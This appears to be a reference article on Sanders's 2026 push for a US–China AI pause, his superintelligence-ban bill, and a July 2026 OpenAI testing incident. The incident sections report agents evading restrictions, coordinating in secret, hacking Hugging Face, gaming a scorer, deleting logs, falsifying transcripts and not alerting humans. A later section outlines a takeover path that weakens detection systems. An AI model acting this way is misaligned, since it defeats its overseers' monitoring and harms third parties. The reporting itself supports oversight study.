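# Bernie Sanders's call for Trump and Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence

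## What Sanders asked for, and who could grant it

In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders asked President Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The treaty would pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. Sanders timed the request to Xi's planned visit to the White House on 24 September, which ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counts as the two leaders' second summit of the year.

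The appeal was public by 13 September, when Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* (2026) appeared. Sanders (2026) repeated it to Trump on 20 September in a post on Substack, a newsletter site. He is an independent senator from Vermont who usually votes with the Democrats. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, places him among the most vocal critics of AI in Congress. The power to negotiate for the United States belongs to the president, so Sanders's formal role in any treaty would be to cast one of the Senate's hundred votes on it afterwards.

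### How the United States would make such an agreement

The Constitution allows the president to make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The president's negotiators settle a text with the other government, and the president or a delegate signs it. Signing does not bring the treaty into force. The president sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee examines it and drafts a resolution of consent, often with conditions. The president can ratify the treaty only if the Senate approves the resolution. If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67 votes. Neither party has held that many seats since the mid-1960s, so a treaty needs support from both.

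The Senate can take months or years to consent to a treaty after it is signed. It consented to New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, in 2010, about eight months after the signing. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the Senate consented more than four years later, in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26.

A president without 67 Senate votes for a treaty can use an executive agreement instead. Congress may approve one by simple majorities in both houses, or the president may conclude one alone on matters within the president's own powers. Either kind can bind the United States under international law as firmly as a treaty does, but an agreement that rests on one president's signature may last no longer than that president's term. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016; Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.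 Presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved, so a two-thirds vote is no guarantee either. Trump could deliver an executive agreement faster than the treaty Sanders asked for.

Neither instrument would necessarily stop a company from building a model. A treaty binds governments, and leading American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop only if American law required it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is not domestic law unless its own terms make it so or Congress passes a statute to carry it out. Criminal penalties need a statute in any case. Eighteen months after the Senate consented to the chemical weapons treaty, Congress passed a separate act that made it a crime for private persons to make or possess chemical weapons and opened private chemical plants to inspection. An AI treaty would need a similar act specifying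 which work must stop, which agency would check compliance and what the penalties would be. As a senator, Sanders can work on domestic legislation, and on 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would impose the pause and the ban on American companies whether or not China agreed.

Trump could not easily do the same by decree. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI developers report their largest training projects to the government, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Ordering companies to stop goes much further than requiring reports, and a court would ask which statute permits it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman for seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress.

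In China the decision would be Xi's, because he leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. Formally, the State Council, China's cabinet, handles negotiations, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. But the Party controls both, so neither can block an agreement independently, as the US Senate can. Beijing can also reach its AI companies readily, because since 2023 developers have had to file public chatbots with the national internet regulator.

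### The terms of the request

Sanders's phrase "advanced AI" corresponds roughly to *frontier AI*, the most capable AI models at a given time, such as Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Email spam filters don't qualify, and models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer do, because newer models have surpassed them. The Trump administration's June order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also uses the word "frontier", in a section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment."

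An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. A chatbot given a faulty program suggests a correction, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again.

*Compute* is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common estimate for training a language model is

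compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take some 190 years over it. Ten thousand such chips, at full speed, would take a week. Frontier training therefore happens in large data centers, and a rule can set its threshold in FLOP: Biden's 2023 order asked for reports on models above 10²⁶.

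*Superintelligence* is AI more capable than any human across most kinds of thinking. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else, but a system that outdid the best chemists, lawyers, programmers and military planners at their own work would qualify. No company has announced such a system. Sanders defines superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control," according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. His definition requires both ability and independence, and a system might in principle have the first without the second.

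The second test is *loss of control*, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A clear example would be a model that copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach and kept running after the developer shut down the original. Sanders argues that something close to this has already happened. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around the company's restrictions, reached the internet and hacked into another company's computers. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The agents' escape from supervision was serious, but it was temporary.

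People often confuse a pause, a ban and pacing, which are three different things governments might do about advanced AI. A *pause* temporarily halts the development of more capable frontier AI until stated conditions are met. In Sanders's bill, for example, the pause would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders named no condition for ending the treaty's pause in his post of 20 September, so negotiators would have to set one. A *ban* is a lasting prohibition. Under the same bill, no company could build or deploy superintelligence even after the pause ended. *Pacing* means slowing frontier development without stopping it. For example, companies might release one major new model a year instead of three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed pacing on 12 September, and Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*,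 reports that he wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit."

### "Super intelligence" in official American usage

The White House now uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly than Sanders uses "superintelligence." On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," or "SI," in official letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. "SI" therefore includes a film recommendation service,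 which is not what Sanders wants to ban.

Spelling is only a partial guide to which meaning is intended. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, and the order uses two capitalized words. But Sanders meant the hypothetical system when he wrote "super intelligence" in his post of 20 September, nine days before the order. The summit documents are even easier to misread. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" and to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue." Those talks are about AI in general, not a ban on superintelligence.

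Usage still varies in the United States. Trump has called people who keep the old term "the enemy," while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to go on using it. Giella found both terms on the same State Department web page. On 13 November, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be the cause. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that Mullin first corrected the reporter's "AI" to "SI."

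### AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Axios, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said when the company released Astra that the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The best Chinese models, from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind, though a University of Hong Kong professor quoted by Forlini says the gap is shrinking. A pause would therefore begin with the American companies ahead.

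### Dates, April to December 2026

- 29 April: Sanders convened American and Chinese scientists to discuss the dangers of AI, the subject of Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).
- 11 May: Sanders urged Trump and Xi to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.
- 2 June: Trump signed the order on advanced AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Executive Order* (2026).
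- July: News broke that OpenAI's agents had evaded the company's restrictions.
- 10 August: Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, reported Sanders's letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
- 3 September: Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- 12 September: Amodei proposed pacing; Sanders's appeal to Trump and Xi was in the press by the next day.
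- 14 September: Trump and China's foreign ministry each dismissed the American calls for a slowdown, Forlini reported.
- 23 September: Lawmakers unveiled the bill, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported.
- 24–25 September: Trump and Xi met in Washington; The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) covers the main AI result.
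- 29 September: Trump signed the renaming order, and technology executives signed a separate accord, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- 1 December: Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency," Giella reported.

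## How Sanders came to call for a pause and a treaty

### Jobs, wealth and data centers

Sanders's initial concern about AI was its effect on jobs. On 6 October 2025, as the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, he released a report on what the technology could do to workers. He warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years while billionaires grew richer, according to his office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so losses on that scale would be unprecedented.

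Sanders broke the figure down in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an article for The Guardian late in 2025. He wrote that AI could replace 89% of fast-food workers, 64% of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses. Most of the article is a list of questions about who controls AI and what it will do to work, democracy, friendship, the environment and war. In the opening paragraph and again in his last set of questions, he raised the fear that AI could take control of the planet from humans. He had recently held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. Sanders therefore had this fear in mind from the start, but he had no policy to address it.

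In a television interview in late December, Sanders suggested a moratorium on data centers to slow AI down, and he said the "science-fiction fear" of AI running the world was not so outrageous, according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI, says 'science-fiction fear' of it running the world*. He was still most worried about income, and asked how people would pay for food, health care and rent if machines did most of the work. He complained that Congress had not seriously discussed the question, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

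In February 2026 Sanders took the same message to Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, where he called on the country to "slow this thing down," a phrase in the headline of an article republished by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to stop all new data center construction until "strong national safeguards" existed. These would include measures against mass job losses and limits on increases in household electricity prices, according to *Bernie takes on AI* (2026), an article from The Hill.

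Frontier training needs large data centers, so a halt to construction would eventually limit it, but only indirectly. Companies could keep training more capable models in existing centers or build new ones abroad. The reasons Sanders gave were also mainly economic. He told The New Republic, in *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*, that he was not promising to save every job but wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1990s trade agreements, which enriched corporations and left many manufacturing towns poorer. Even so, the March bill, like the pause he would demand in September, called for stopping immediately and resuming once safeguards existed.

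### The Capitol panel of 29 April 2026

Sanders turned to the danger of superintelligence, and to China, at an event in the Capitol on 29 April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) has the fullest account. The panel lasted about 75 minutes and brought together two researchers from North American universities and two from Chinese institutions, who joined by video. Sanders began by recalling that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he said the Senate had never seriously discussed it.

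All four panelists agreed that such warnings, including Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated, but they had different dangers in mind.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI was probably a lot higher than 20%. He argued that companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at every job, without knowing how to control them. He compared the result to a zoo, where the smartest species is outside the cages. Tegmark also rejected competition with China as an excuse for weak rules. He had met the mother of a boy who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and said it made no sense to allow such harm for profit "because China."

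David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, expected that AI labs could reach superintelligence within five years at their current pace. He compared building it to summoning an alien species much smarter than people, and said humans would then find it very hard to stay relevant in society, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

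Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was more concerned about existing AI systems. He argued that they pose catastrophic risks even before superintelligence arrives, because people overestimate how much the technology understands. His institute had sorted threats to AI safety into 94 classes, and he attributed all of them to human behavior in models' training data.

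Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. He said international efforts to govern the technology were fragmented because the risks are uncertain and the United States and China distrust each other. He called the idea of a race between the two countries inaccurate and saw shared interests in safety research and in giving the rest of the world access to AI.

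Tegmark's and Krueger's arguments lead fairly directly to a ban on superintelligence, but Zeng's does not, because a ban on future systems would leave today's models in use. Neither Chinese scientist could commit the Chinese government to anything, although Xue's position gave him more standing than an ordinary academic guest.

Critics objected partly to that connection to the Chinese state. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a leading figure in the administration's AI policy, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." Responsible Statecraft reported that Bessent saw more danger in letting any country other than the United States set the global standard for AI. In a post quoted in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, he compared the invitation to asking Hugo Chávez, the late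 socialist president of Venezuela, for advice on running the economy. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* described both guests as linked to China's science ministry and as supporters of its preferred model of AI governance. Semafor reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also criticized the invitation, but did not give his reasons.

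Sanders replied that if Trump could meet Xi, as he was about to do in Beijing, American scientists could meet Chinese ones. He told reporters that competition between the countries did not rule out cooperation on making AI safe. This is a good answer to the complaint about the guest list. It is a weaker answer to Bessent's point about standards, because any treaty with China would give it a say in the rules that American companies follow, which Sanders was willing to accept and Bessent was not.

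### Three aims for the US–China talks

Twelve days after the panel, Sanders set out what he wanted from Trump and Xi. In a statement published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, he listed three aims:

1. Leading scientists should share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behavior.
2. The two governments should ensure that AI models are safe and effective.
3. They should make progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence.

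A red line in this sense is something no AI system may do, such as copying itself to other computers without permission.

The statement is dated 11 May without a year, but its contents place it in 2026. Sanders referred to the scientists he had convened at the Capitol and to talks between Trump and Xi "this week," and the two leaders met in Beijing on 14 May 2026. He had therefore asked for a treaty against superintelligence almost four months before he announced his bill, and two months before the OpenAI incident that later became central to his case. He was already comparing Trump and Xi with Reagan and Gorbachev, but he had not yet asked either government for a pause.

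In June, Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares and use its votes to influence the companies' decisions. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would pay dividends to the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). The plan fits awkwardly with a pause, because the dividends depend on the companies continuing to make money from AI, and a pause could cost them a great deal. The fund could in principle use its votes to slow development, but Sanders soon asked for a much more direct measure.

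### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a collection of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without the internet. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

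Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they began leaving messages for one another in an internal OpenAI system meant for other purposes, and some reached the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

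Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also examine how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version did not include. They assigned one another tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests so that others could learn from the result.

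The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the company's systems, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents turned to OpenAI's own research network, where they gained administrator access to a group of computers on 19 July. A security alert that day prompted OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It reported no effect on customer data or its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

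### The August letter to company heads

The news gave Sanders a concrete example of what the April panelists had described in general terms. It also prompted people inside the industry to act. On 29 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of those companies were asking Washington to help with a plan to slow AI down.

On 10 August, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to pause AI development and stop building machines that humans cannot control. He shared the letter first with Axios, which published *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). Sanders (2026) wrote that all three companies had reported that models escaped their control, and that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the executives did not.

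Sanders's main argument was that the companies had already promised to stop if the risks outgrew their safeguards. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling, or delay releases, whenever its models' growth outran its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop development if a frontier model posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. OpenAI said the same year that it would halt development at a "critical" threshold until it had strong safeguards. Sanders wrote that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold."

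Sanders had a reasonable case on cybersecurity. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that models in the same class as Astra, which it was about to release, might have "cyber-critical capabilities." It also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had therefore partly done what Sanders asked, though on its own terms and for as long as it chose. It released Astra a week later. All three promises have the same gap, because each lets the company decide whether it has crossed the line.

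Sanders's other example was less convincing. He warned that AI had created new viruses for the first time, and that in the wrong hands such work could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. Scientists at Stanford made the viruses, which infect bacteria, according to the Washington Examiner. They may show that the methods are improving, but a virus that infects bacteria is far from being a weapon against people.

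The letter was entirely domestic. Sanders addressed three American executives, threatened them with American legislation and did not mention China.

### The articles of early September

That changed when Sanders addressed a largely conservative audience in *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI*, which The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* dates to 1 September. He began with jobs, privacy, children's mental health and electricity prices, then turned to the OpenAI incident. He called on company heads to pause the development of increasingly powerful AI immediately. "And that pause must be international in scope," he wrote. He said Trump and Xi, who were due to meet in Washington later that month, should negotiate an agreement to protect humanity from an AI disaster.

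Sanders had first called for a treaty in May and a pause in August. He now combined the two demands and wanted governments to agree on the pause as well. The Rundown AI pointed out that he did not say how to measure "more powerful," who would inspect the companies or when work could resume.

Two days later, as he and Casar announced their bill, Sanders called for both the pause and the ban in his Substack essay *Pause AI Development NOW*. The essay rests almost entirely on the OpenAI incident. Much more was known about the incident by then, because both OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators had published their reports on 26 August. Sanders admitted that he was not a computer scientist and was repeating what he had been told.

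### How accurate was Sanders's account?

Sanders wrote that more than 1,000 agents had found their way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. His numbers match those of Wijk and colleagues, who counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, along with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Only some of these agents worked out how to reach the internet themselves, and they shared the method with the rest. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, so most did not. But agents that found the board were easily drawn in. Among 533 that had been using it for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

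Sanders's quotations are genuine, but he presented them misleadingly. His essay opens with four lines from what he called a "conversation" and described as real messages between agents. Only one of them, "Go. Sacrifice final now," was a message. The other three come from the private reasoning of three different agents. One of these, "Sacrifice rational," was the receiving agent's reasoning after it got the message, but Sanders printed the two lines in the opposite order. "Sacrifice" here meant ending a test run early and probably giving up the score, though it sounds like death to a reader who does not know the background.

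Sanders described the agents' motive more accurately than the early press coverage did. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the agents had broken in to steal answers. Sanders wrote that they wanted to find out how they were being evaluated. The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. For about 60, that interest was the main motive, while roughly 30 were mostly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. These labels came from an AI classifier that the investigators did not have time to check in detail.

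Sanders also wrote, correctly, that the agents "tried to cover their tracks by deleting evidence." Some deleted logs within their reach, even though they recognized that those were probably not the records that counted. Others learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. Sanders left out whom the agents were trying to fool. Wherever they explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, they were thinking of the automated scorer. Attempts to mislead people were rare, and the clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious files at Hugging Face. The behavior is therefore less sinister than Sanders's wording suggests, but not entirely reassuring, because a human investigator would have relied on the same transcripts.

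"Not one AI agent told a human about what was happening," Sanders wrote, and the investigators found no agent that did. In three to six cases an agent considered telling a human but decided against it, sometimes because reporting was not its task. Sanders did not mention that some agents refused to participate. One called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to join, according to OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

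In the Fox News article, Sanders claims that OpenAI took "nearly two weeks" to discover the breach. That is a slight exaggeration if the delay is counted from 8 July, when agents reached the internet. The decisive alert came eleven days later, on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems.

The delay was much longer when counted from the first warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, security staff rebuilt the system and cleared the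 old messages, but the managers in charge did not realize what the messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July. Sanders could have made the stronger criticism that OpenAI had the evidence for weeks and did not act on it.

He also shortened two quotations in ways that changed their meaning. OpenAI wrote that "without proper safeguards" capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. Sanders left out "without proper safeguards." He quoted Cotra as saying that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." In her essay, that sentence begins with a comparison to the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, and she was describing how far AI behavior had moved since then. Without the comparison, the line reads like an estimate of how close the world is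 to disaster.

### How close the incident came to loss of control

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the incident was far more severe than she had expected and than any earlier public case. More than 1,000 agents had worked together for days on a goal that nobody had given them, whereas a typical case six months before involved one agent editing a test so that it would pass.

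In a passage she expanded on 30 August, Cotra described how another jump of that size could lead to a takeover. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she expected frontier agents to be capable of by about the end of February 2027. The agents would then recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would gain control of the company and the development of later models. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those models, which would give the agents a route to physical power. The July agents were not attempting any of this. Cotra worries that they hid so little because they were trying to fool a scorer, and that agents trying to fool people could have hidden much more.

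One reader of her essay questioned whether "rogue agency" was the right description. The reader suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. Another reader listed ways AI might seize power, from robot armies to biological weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. This second objection partly misses Cotra's forecast, which gives six months only for the first step.

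OpenAI's findings also support a more cautious reading. When the company repeated the tests with the instructions and software used in public ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI's main failure was not switching on protections it already had. But OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the company's safeguards.

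The July incident was not a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, and OpenAI ended the tests and locked the research model away. The investigators did not report agents resisting a shutdown, and some agents gave up their own runs for the group. But people can only stop what they notice, and for eleven days OpenAI's staff did not understand what their agents were doing. The agents also recognized that they were exceeding their instructions, but this rarely held them back. The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can fail to supervise its models, but much weaker evidence for Sanders's broader claim that the companies cannot control the technology at all.

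Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would not have covered the July agents, because none of them was smarter than every human. Rules limited to public releases would also have missed most of them, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI was testing internally. A pause that lasted until a regulator had approved how companies train and test their models would have come closer to addressing the problem, if the regulator could inspect the companies' internal work.

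## The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put into American law most of what Sanders wants from the treaty. It also contains his most detailed definition of superintelligence, so it is the best guide to what such a treaty would cover.

### Announcement, introduction and status

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September but did not introduce it that day. A member of Congress introduces a bill by filing its text, after which it receives a number and goes to a committee. Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" in its release, and Axios noted that the full text was not yet available. Some outlets still reported that the bill had been introduced, including the government technology publication MeriTalk and the Washington Examiner, in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*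 (2026).

The bill's text came out on Wednesday 23 September, the day before Xi's visit. Cappelletti (2026) was the first to report it, for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill still had no number that afternoon. It later became S. 5493, the number on the Senate text linked in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill was therefore formally introduced on 23 September or very soon after, and the reports of 3 September were premature.

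Sanders sponsors the bill in the Senate and Casar in the House. Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call named any other sponsor. A bill to create a department would normally go to the Senate committee on homeland security and governmental affairs, although the commerce committee handles technology. Republicans chair both committees and decide which bills get a hearing. Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to file it again.

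### Two definitions of superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system that meets either definition would be illegal under the bill.

The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks." It also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a company could not escape the ban by leaving out the last component.

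The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity," and the summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

The wording seems to have changed by 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first definition in the published text as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call and Cappelletti also wrote "exceeds" and left out "match." The second definition now mentioned the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

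The bill as worded on 3 September would have banned both artificial general intelligence, which merely matches people, and superintelligence, which usually means something well beyond that. The later wording is still broader than Sanders's own phrase, "an artificial mind smarter than any human," because beating human performance could mean beating an average person.

### Does Astra meet the first definition?

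Astra, which OpenAI's president has said may already count as artificial general intelligence, is a good test case.

The answer depends first on which humans Astra has to match. Few ordinary adults can write a working program, draft a contract, translate Japanese into Portuguese and solve university physics problems. A leading model can do all four, so Astra almost certainly matches an ordinary adult across a broad range of tasks.

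The comparison with professionals is closer and varies by field. Leading models can often complete a day's worth of skilled programming, and OpenAI's models together solved 700 of the 898 hacking tasks in ExploitGym. AI has also proved mathematical results that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so in parts of mathematics it already competes with the best people alive. But lawyers and doctors do much more than complete separate tasks, and success at a day's programming is weak evidence that a model could run a two-year clinical trial.

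If the standard is outperforming the best human in every field, Astra does not meet it on present evidence. It would have to outdo the best diplomats, trial lawyers and physicians as well as the best programmers, and OpenAI has not claimed that it can.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. In an invented example, the new department tests Astra against experienced professionals on 100 tasks, and Astra wins 35, draws 25 and loses 40. Astra matches or exceeds the professionals on 60 tasks, a broad range by any ordinary reading, so it would be illegal under the summary of 3 September. But it beats them on only 35, less than half, so it would be legal under the text that Stan describes. The same model could become illegal under that text too if the examiners replaced some of the nursing and teaching tasks with programming and accounting. The word "cognitive" helps only a little, because it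 excludes tasks like lifting a patient but not noticing that the patient needs help.

The examiners would also have to decide what to test. Astra is less capable when it answers questions on its own than when it can use software tools, and a thousand copies working together may be more capable still. The bill covers an AI "system," which could mean any of these.

A prosecutor could therefore quote OpenAI's president, while the company's lawyers could point to everything Astra does badly. This ambiguity is a serious weakness in a law that carries prison sentences, because the Constitution requires criminal statutes to give people fair notice of what they prohibit. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for being too vague. Sanders and Casar could reduce the problem by naming the comparison group and testing method in the bill, or by explicitly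 directing the department to choose them. They could also replace the comparison with a limit on compute.

### Testing for the power to disempower humanity

The second definition is closer to what worries Sanders, but it is harder to test. Nobody can directly measure whether a system could disempower humanity, because a full test would require letting the system try.

Evaluators would have to test component skills, such as whether a system can break into secure computers, copy itself, deceive its supervisors or help design a weapon, and then judge whether those skills would together enable it to defeat humanity. A system might have every skill tested and still be unable to combine them over months against human resistance. It might also lack one skill and pay a person to supply it.

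They would also need to set the probability of success at which a plan counts as a "sufficient" capability, presumably somewhere between one in a million and one in ten. The summary gives no figure, and nobody knows how to estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten.

The task is harder still before the system exists, and Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the department before development. Developers can use small training runs to predict fairly well how a larger model's average error in predicting text will fall, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular skill will appear. The most practical method is probably to test a model at intervals during training and stop training if its dangerous skills approach a set limit. This would catch some systems early, but only after a partly trained version existed.

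A good result would not be conclusive either. The July agents tried to deceive a scorer they only suspected was there, and a system able to disempower humanity would presumably be better at hiding its capabilities.

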